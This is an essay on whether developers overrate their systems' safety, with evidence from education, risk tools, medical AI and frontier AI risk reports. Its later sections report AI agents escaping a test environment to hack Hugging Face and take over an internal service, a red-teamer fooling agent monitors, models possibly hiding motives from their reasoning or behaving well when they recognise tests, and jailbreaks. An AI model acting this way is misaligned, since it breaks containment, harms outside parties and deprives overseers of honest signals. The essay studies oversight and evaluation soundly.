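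Some of the answers are evidence against this bias. Developers tended to give a risk higher priority when nobody yet understood how to reduce it, although wishful thinking might have led them to ignore it. Of the 35 developers, 17 worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards also relied on language models. One called a disclaimer the team had used "a crappy solution". But Lee and colleagues recruited only people at one company who had already dealt with such risks, so other developers may be less frank or less aware.

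*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 software developers who use coding agents, suggests that knowing about risks is not enough to make people check more carefully. The agents write code and ask permission for actions such as running commands or reading files. The respondents did not make the agents, so the survey can't show how people judge a system they built.

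Of the respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved six of the seven kinds of action in the survey without close review more often than the others did.

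One possible explanation, similar to the normalisation of deviance, is that someone who has approved hundreds of requests without trouble may stop reading them. But Wu and colleagues did not record how many requests people received, and they suggest that experienced users may watch the agent as it works and interrupt it instead of reviewing each request. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible. The answers are self-reports from a single point in time, so some people may have heard of incidents *because* they approved requests carelessly and something went wrong.

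The respondents checked actions more closely when they had something concrete to look at. Those who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. For the refund agent, a screen showing whose account will receive the money might work better than another warning about fraud.

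### Reasons to find danger

Developers also have incentives to be cautious. A company can lose customers after a public failure, and it may have to pay for the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

However, the effect of liability depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the shop must pay 200 euros for each harmful action and saves 1,000 euros a day by using the agent. An engineer who expects two harmful actions a day will want to launch, because she expects to pay only 400 euros a day. A colleague who expects twenty will want to wait, since the shop would pay 4,000. If the colleague is right, liability has failed to deter the engineer because she expects to pay a tenth of the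 true amount. Liability can also make records less complete, if staff avoid writing down doubts that a court might later read.

Some critics accuse AI companies of the opposite error, exaggerating how dangerous their systems are. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat warnings about all-powerful AI as part of the hype that sells it. Others suspect large companies of encouraging fear to bring about rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its text-writing model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing possible misuse, critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

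OpenAI may have overestimated the danger in that case, although a lack of reported misuse over nine months, while only smaller versions were public, is weak evidence of that. The critics are right that a company can gain from sounding alarmed. But its warnings are usually about what AI could do in the future or in the wrong hands, while a release decision depends on whether this product, with its safeguards, is safe enough now. A company can profit from exaggerating those broader dangers while understating the risks of its own product, since a model that seems both extremely powerful and well controlled is easy to sell. Incentives to exaggerate danger therefore don't reliably cancel out incentives to overestimate safety.

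### Answering to an audience

Experiments reviewed by Kunda show that having to explain their judgments to somebody else can help people judge better, but only if they know about it before they see the evidence. People who expected to justify their views on a simulated murder trial relied less on whatever evidence they had heard first. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions of how others would answer a personality test were more accurate and less overconfident. People who learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to explain themselves judged no better than people who never had to.

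Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that being accountable most reliably makes people think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached a judgment than what it was. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

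When people know what their audience thinks, they can save effort by agreeing with it. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to their own constituency over the most accurate information. An engineer who reports to a manager eager to launch may do the same.

An openly sceptical audience can strengthen people's commitment to a decision they have already made. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes an experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which people playing administrators stuck most firmly to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and their board doubted the policy. The board's doubts gave them more reason to defend their earlier decision. A sceptical reviewer who first appears after the refund agent has launched may likewise find an engineer who is more committed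 to it than before. The reviewer could do more good by telling her, before the first test, that she will have to explain how she chose the scenarios and scored the doubtful cases.

Accountability can also make people too thorough. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), which is about intelligence analysts, notes that accountability can make people more easily distracted by information of little diagnostic value. An engineer who has to defend her assessment might fill it with hundreds of easy tests that provide almost no evidence about theft.

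Tetlock and Mellers also compare holding people responsible for results with holding them responsible for methods. Judging by results rewards luck when failures are rare. If a careless launch has a 10% chance of causing a serious loss within a year, about nine in ten careless teams will have a clean year and may get a bonus for it. Judging by methods avoids this, but it can turn into paperwork that impresses superiors without improving anyone's judgment. Tetlock and Mellers note that organisations can combine the two. The shop could score the engineer's forecasts of common errors, which it can check within weeks, and judge her work on rare errors by how she looked for them.

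## How developers' own results compare with outsiders' results

If people judge their own products too favourably, those products should do better in their makers' tests than in other people's. Few studies have compared the two for AI agents, but researchers have done so for school programmes, questionnaires that predict violence, psychotherapies and medical AI. The makers usually report better results, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to bias, because makers and outsiders rarely run the same test on the same people.

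### School programmes

In education, developers and outsiders have sometimes tested the same product. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) draws on a US Department of Education archive of studies that compare pupils who followed a teaching programme with pupils who did not. Effects were 1.7 times as large in studies that the developer ran or paid for as in independent studies of the same programme, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies.

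Suppose a programme lifts an average pupil to the 58th percentile in independent studies. In the developer's own studies, where the effect would be 1.7 times as large, the same pupil would reach about the 63rd. A school comparing published results could therefore buy the worse of two programmes because only its developer had tested it.

An earlier version of the analysis, described in The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study, and for those, the gains were about 80% larger in the developers' studies. The researchers counted a study as the developer's even if the developer had hired somebody else to do it. Some of the gap may therefore come from people who didn't build the programme, and the IKEA effect can't explain that part.

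Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave disappointing results unpublished. An independent researcher usually has a funder who expects a report whatever the results, while a developer can call a failed trial a pilot and not publish it. Selective publication alone could produce a large gap between developers' results and outsiders'. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.20 standard deviations, and chance typically moves each study's result up or down by 0.15. If the developer publishes only the better half of its studies, the published results will average about 0.32, or 1.6 times the true effect, even if it ran every study perfectly. Few developers can be hiding half their studies, but they could produce the same gap by hiding fewer if they also made choices within each study that favoured the programme.

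The Hechinger Report gives two examples of such choices. In one developer's study, the researchers dropped some pupils from the programme group after random assignment. Developers also often write their own tests, which can match the programme's content more closely than a general reading or mathematics test does. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises an analysis of 645 education studies in which effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests.

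Rebecca Wolf, who led the research, told The Hechinger Report that she suspected fraud in some cases but not all. She thought developers believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best.

### Questionnaires that predict violence

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use standard questionnaires to judge whether somebody is likely to offend again. This is closer to a safety assessment than a reading test is, because a mistake can lead to a dangerous person being released or a harmless one being detained. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) collected results for nine common questionnaires from 83 studies, with 104 samples and 30,165 people.

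Accuracy was measured with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool rated someone who later offended as moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for someone who did not. A useless tool scores 1. Studies by a tool's own designers averaged 6.22, and independent studies averaged 3.08. If a tool wrongly flags 30% of people who do not later offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it correctly flags 73% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means it correctly flags 57%.

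The evidence is weaker than the two averages suggest. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the comparison mixes different tools. Of the 92 independent samples, 37 tested one of three tools that no designer's study covered. The most common of these, the Psychopathy Checklist, was originally developed to measure personality, not to predict crime. The researchers also found no clear difference between designers and outsiders when they grouped people rated as moderate risk with those rated as low risk.

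Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether there was a gap. One found that designers' studies reported somewhat stronger predictions, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.28 in other studies. Designers of two of the tools then re-analysed the research on those tools, added unpublished studies, and found similar results whoever had done the testing. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found no gap. The designers may have been right, since they knew the studies well and had included unpublished ones. But they also had an interest in finding no gap, so their work could have had the same bias it was testing for.

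Readers could not easily account for such interests. A designer or translator of the tool co-wrote 25 of the 83 studies, and none of the 25 listed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for such disclosures.

### Psychotherapists and their preferred therapies

Researchers who compare two psychotherapies often prefer one of them, perhaps because they trained in it or helped to develop it. Psychologists call this preference researcher allegiance. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found that the therapy the researchers preferred tended to do better. The correlation between allegiance and results was moderate, at about 0.26.

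People who look for bias can be biased too. A blog post, *allegiance effects* (2016), reports another finding from the same paper, that reviewers who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find it. An outside evaluator who expects AI companies to overrate their systems could likewise decide unclear cases against those companies.

A researcher may also prefer a therapy because it works better. Her preference would then match the results without having distorted them. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation. If it were right, the association between allegiance and results in their analysis should have been zero, but it was substantial. This is better evidence of bias than a simple correlation, though it can't show whether the researchers' preferences affected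 how they delivered the therapies, measured the results or chose which results to publish.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known comparison for AI concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. One measure of such a model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random scores would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

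Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an area under the curve of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model by then. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, it raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

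Much of the disagreement was about what counted as a correct prediction. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients because clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The refund team would make a similar mistake if it counted a payment as harmful only when its own staff had noticed and reversed it. The agent could then get an excellent score while paying thieves whom nobody noticed.

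According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected to the study, saying that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently.

The definition of sepsis can matter this much. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a newer Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. With the same model and patients, the score was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions they used. With the definition that gave 0.89, the score fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which often means the doctor already suspects sepsis.

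Epic released this second version in 2022, replacing the old model with a different type that each hospital could adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new model scored between 0.82 and 0.92, about as well as in Epic's own tests (0.83 to 0.86). The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

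Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, had also worked on the critical 2021 study. Their agreement with Epic five years later is good evidence that the first result did not come from hostility to the company. It also suggests that developers can correct an overestimate once outsiders have shown them its source.

The second version still raises many false alarms. When hospitals set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Its performance scores may also be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis. However, the researchers found no rise in recorded cases. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

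### Epic's other tools

The sepsis model became famous because the gap was so large, which makes it a poor guide to the typical gap. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected every outside test of Epic's prediction tools they could find, 22 studies in all. The scores mean the same thing as the sepsis scores.

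| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Outsiders' figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

Outsiders found lower scores than Epic did for all six tools, but the gap is tiny for two and small for a third. The gaps should be more alike if Epic's staff simply favoured whatever they had built. The differences suggest that some tools had specific problems, such as the definition used for sepsis.

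Some of the larger gaps are also partly due to which patients outsiders chose. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients and found 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, roughly halfway between the pooled figure and Epic's own. Predicting who will die soon may be harder when everyone has advanced cancer than when the group includes many healthy people.

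### The same developers, different data

In medical research, external validation means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. Developers often run this test themselves. In those cases the evaluator hasn't changed, so any drop in performance gives an idea of how large the gap between developers' and outsiders' results can be without favouritism.

AI models often do worse on independent data than in their developers' own tests, though some do as well or better. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, looked at six models that had both kinds of test, and all six did somewhat worse on independent data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists results that vary widely. One model that recognises the disease from people's voices fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on new speakers, while another that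 uses brain scans rose from 96.4% to 98.2% accuracy at a different hospital. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review of AI for an eye cancer, the models in three studies had external tests and generally did as well on them as on the studies' own data, or better.

Most developers never find out how well their model works on data from elsewhere. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, an October 2026 review, covers 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Only 21 tested the model on such data, and 136 had no clear independent test. For diabetes, 11 of 47 studies used an independent group of patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (2026). A developer who reports only the internal score may be sincere, but anyone who uses that score to predict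 how the model will do at another hospital will probably expect too much.

The gap is larger when the new testers are trying to make a system fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the defences' developers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The new tests were much more demanding, so the gap mainly reflects how weak the earlier ones were.

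### Cynical and high-fidelity readings

Criminologists have argued about how to interpret such gaps. In 2005 Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan reported that programmes to prevent reoffending had large effects when their developers tested them and none when independent evaluators did. Manuel Eisner contrasted two explanations in 2009. On the cynical view, developers' hopes or financial interests distort how they design, analyse and report their trials. On the high-fidelity view, developers get accurate results because they deliver the programme properly, while outsiders deliver it poorly.

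The high-fidelity view holds that developers get better results than outsiders because they run the system as intended. This is plausible for AI agents. A team that builds a refund agent for a shop knows which model version works best with its instructions and which settings make the agent lose track of an order. An outsider who gets a setting wrong may record failures that the shop's customers would never see.

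The gap could also arise because developers choose to work with unusually competent prisons, schools or hospitals, where almost any programme would go well. Outsiders may test a product on people it was not meant for, or may want it to fail. Singh and colleagues suggest that designers of violence risk assessment tools may train users more carefully, leave poor results unpublished, and test the tool on people similar to those they developed it for. They found no sign that training or agreement between raters explained the gap, but many studies included no information about either.

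An ordinary comparison can't distinguish the cynical view from the high-fidelity view, because the developer sets up and scores one test while the outsider sets up and scores the other. An experiment could separate setup from scoring. The refund team and an outsider would each set up the agent, and each would then score the conversations from both versions without knowing who set up which. The table uses invented numbers to show how many harmful actions they would report per 10,000 conversations if one view or the other were entirely right.

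| Who sets up the agent | Who scores it | Cynical view | High-fidelity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | 5 | 5 |
| Developer | Outsider | 20 | 5 |
| Outsider | Developer | 5 | 20 |
| Outsider | Outsider | 20 | 20 |

Most published comparisons include only the first and last rows, where the two views predict the same numbers, and omit the middle rows, where the predictions differ. A real experiment would probably give results between the extremes. It would also have to vary who chooses the test conversations, because a developer who scores every conversation fairly may still have picked easy ones.

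If developers had to register every study before starting it, others could see how many they never published. If developers and outsiders scored the same transcripts, any remaining difference would come from the scoring. Education researchers can already compare studies of the same programme, as Wolf and colleagues did. This rules out the possibility that developers test better programmes, but not the possibility that the teaching is better in their trials.

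Even if the high-fidelity view is right, a developer's result may be a bad basis for deciding whether to release a system. Suppose the refund team sells its agent to 50 other shops, whose staff set it up in an afternoon. The team's figure of five harmful actions would be accurate for an agent the team looks after, but the outsider's figure of 20 would be closer to what those shops' customers experience. The team would overestimate its product's safety even though it had correctly judged everything it saw.

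### Who doubts a system most

An older argument in sociology implies that people should be unlikely to overrate what they make. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Guidance engineers and others who produced the knowledge about accuracy were quite uncertain about it, because they knew how many assumptions it depended on. People who were committed to the missiles but took no part in producing that knowledge were more confident. Opponents and supporters of rival weapons, who were even further from the work, had strong doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users are at the bottom of a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

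The same thing could happen in the shop. The engineer knows that her 300 test conversations are variations on a dozen scenarios and that she was unsure how to score four of them. Her manager sees a report that all 300 were clean, and the board may see only the word "passed".

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged this account in 2005, after years of fieldwork among American climate modellers. She found that modellers were often less critical of their own models than the certainty trough would predict, and that some scientists who worked mainly with weather observations were quicker to see the weaknesses. Modellers had spent years on their models and built careers on them. No one can know every part of a climate model, so each modeller also depends on parts that other people wrote. This made it hard to separate producers from users, a distinction the certainty trough depends on.

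MacKenzie and Lahsen relied mostly on interviews and observation. Neither compared people's confidence with the accuracy of the missiles or models, so neither could show whose level of doubt was right. But their disagreement is useful for AI because agent developers are both producers and users. The refund team wrote its agent's instructions and is a committed user of a model that another company trained. If MacKenzie is right, the team is likely to worry about its instructions and trust the model too much. Some of the IBM developers' answers fit this pattern, since many doubted their own safeguards and one trusted the larger models.

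Developers may also doubt the flattering results they report. The studies of schools, violence tools and hospitals compared what people reported, without asking developers what they privately believed. An engineer's serious doubts may go unpublished because a manager left them out or the report had no place for them. An outside evaluator who reads only the report will miss those doubts, and could learn a good deal by asking the engineer which test she would least like to repeat.

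## Frontier AI companies' safety assessments under outside review

A few AI companies now let outsiders read their unpublished safety assessments and question the staff who wrote them. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports claim by claim. Readers can therefore see where a developer's reasoning was weak as well as whether its test scores held up.

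### Arguing that a system is safe

A risk report of this kind is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for oil platforms, railways and aircraft. The refund team's safety case might start from the claim that the agent can safely pay out up to 200 euros without approval. The team would support that claim with narrower ones, such as that the agent pays only the customer who placed the order, and each would have its own tests.

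Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version programming experiment with John Knight, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In a 2011 paper she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm. Wason saw a similar tendency in his students, who kept proposing numbers that fitted their guess.

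The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Its manufacturer had recently led work on a safety case for it when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

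Defenders of safety cases reply that anyone who assesses a system can be biased, and that a written argument at least gives other people specific claims to challenge. If the refund team writes that its agent is safe because it pays only the original customer, rather than reporting only that it passed, a sceptic can ask about stolen gift cards. Some defenders also want the writers to list the reasons why each claim might be false and answer them, which is a formal way of considering the opposite.

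This reply depends on reviewers who have the skill, time and access to challenge the argument. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to check the work properly.

### What METR accepted and disputed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against Anthropic's intentions. The argument relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

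METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion and the first of its three claims, and mostly agrees with the other two. Its main objection concerns the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which Anthropic's staff and software can read. METR thought a model could learn to keep a bad motive out of this text by habit, without ever writing down a plan to do so. It also thought Anthropic had understated the chance that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests.

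Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for mentioning a bad motive may simply stop mentioning it. Although Anthropic was better placed than any outsider to check this, it looked again only when METR asked for details. It then found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

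METR's published agreement also came after much revision. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, a few of them new. The published documents alone therefore make the company's original reasoning look closer to METR's view than it was.

Five months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the same kind of argument for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But this time METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about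 what the model could not do, since the company relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees.

One error that came up during this review had probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The company later told METR that the experiments were flawed and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. A company that consistently favoured its own product would be unlikely to make and publish such a mistake.

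METR's most critical review, published in May 2026, concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. AI that can do AI research might speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because the model could not easily replace even its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company again relied mainly on its staff survey.

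METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey that sixteen employees answered. The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The heading above the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which METR thought might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

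Five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met it. But one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet the threshold. METR thought it more accurate to say that after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

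Anthropic had openly reported the five original answers when it released the model. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change them, although it saw only summaries of those conversations. Checking the answers was sensible, because people sometimes misread survey questions. But Anthropic asked only the people whose answers were unwelcome. If one of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. The refund team makes the same mistake when it rechecks only the conversations that its scoring program has flagged as harmful.

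### Weak arguments for true conclusions

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in the fields that mattered, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so in the months since its release.

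In May, METR found that Anthropic was surer of its model's safety than its evidence allowed, which is overprecision. This does not show that Anthropic overestimated the model's safety, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. For example, an engineer who says that her agent is safe because most customers are honest has given a bad reason, but the agent may still be safe because the bank reverses payments to a mismatched name.

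Some invented numbers show how little a survey like this can add. A reviewer starts with a 5% suspicion that the risk is higher than "very low". She thinks the survey would come out reassuring 90% of the time if the risk is very low, and 60% of the time even if it isn't, because of how Anthropic worded it. After a reassuring survey, her suspicion should be

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4%

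She then learns that the public has used the model for months without trouble. If she gave that a 95% chance when the risk is very low and a 20% chance when it isn't, her suspicion falls to about 0.7%. Most of her confidence comes from evidence that the company didn't have when it released the model. METR's agreement in May is therefore good news about Opus 4.6 but weak evidence about whether Anthropic had sufficient grounds for its conclusion in February.

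Months without trouble are reassuring only if somebody would have noticed trouble. Nobody can check a claim about catastrophes against the outcome the way hospitals checked Epic's sepsis scores, because even a model with a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe would most likely not do so. METR and Anthropic are both well informed, but when they agree that a risk is very low, they could share a blind spot.

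Anthropic itself has since become less confident. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It had newer and more capable models by then, so the earlier estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. A second change is better evidence of overestimation. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against helping people make known chemical or biological weapons for eleven months, and it revised its past rating of that risk for the worse.

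The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complained that Anthropic conceded several of his objections in its August report but left its conclusions unchanged. Leveson would expect this from people who set out to show that something is safe. It can also be reasonable, since an objection can be correct but too minor to change the result. Anthropic could make it easier to tell which applies by stating in advance what finding would change its conclusion. METR had asked for something similar in 2025.

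### Testing instead of reading

A reviewer who only reads an argument is unlikely to find a weakness that its authors don't know about. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave a METR researcher, David Rein, three weeks to attack some of the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. METR (2026) reported that Rein found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about. Anthropic fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims of the company's risk report.

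METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains how both findings can be true. Rein needed only modest effort to disable or fool the monitors. But he could think and take notes in private, whereas the monitors would have seen a model's notes and caught it almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what he did. Anthropic's conclusion therefore held, but partly because current models have limits that a more capable model might not have.

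This is the clearest case here of insiders missing faults in something they built. It fits the idea of a shared blind spot, although Anthropic's engineers may have had less time to attack their own monitors than someone who did nothing else for three weeks. The problem is not limited to Anthropic. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several new vulnerabilities.

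In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. When asked factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

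*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (Techzine, 2025) reports that o3 was the best behaved of the OpenAI models Anthropic tested. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company's models appeared to be seriously misaligned.

This exercise probably revealed nothing important that the models' owners had missed. OpenAI said it had already seen similar strengths in its own tests, and that the weaknesses generally matched problems it was working on. It welcomed Anthropic's tests of unusual situations, such as whistleblowing, but did not list any serious fault that was new to it among the things it had learned. This is evidence that developers often do know their systems' weaknesses. It also means that OpenAI knew about some of these weaknesses while the models were in use in ChatGPT.

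However, OpenAI said this after seeing the results, when people can easily feel they knew all along. The companies could settle the question next time by writing down predictions before they exchange results. If OpenAI predicted that GPT-4o would help with 2% of harmful requests and Anthropic found that it helped with 15%, OpenAI would have overestimated its model's safety even though it knew the problem existed.

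One of OpenAI's tests in the exercise put its own models at a disadvantage, although a company's tests are usually assumed to favor its products. OpenAI had built the test from conversations in which people had led its models astray, and it replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weak points in the same way. Outside reviewers also make mistakes, and in one jailbreak test Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison.

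### What OpenAI believed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack a real company. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The company therefore overestimated the safety of its testing rather than the safety of a product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later test the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

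This account and OpenAI's technical report of the same day together let readers trace what people at the company knew and did at each point.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | Responders to a security alert found agents in a hacking test using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
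| July 5 to 7 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff repaired the service and resumed the hacking tests |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the test, then connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

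The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For about a week afterwards, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. This weakens any argument that relies on a lack of reported incidents, including part of METR's case for agreeing with Anthropic.

Overconfidence is most plausible as an explanation for the decision on June 27. The responders knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network, so they had the important facts but misjudged them. A test of hacking ability produces alarming activity even when nothing is wrong, and people who watch many such tests may stop being alarmed, as in the normalisation of deviance. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what the responders were thinking. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticises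 the technical report for including none of the employees' reasoning.

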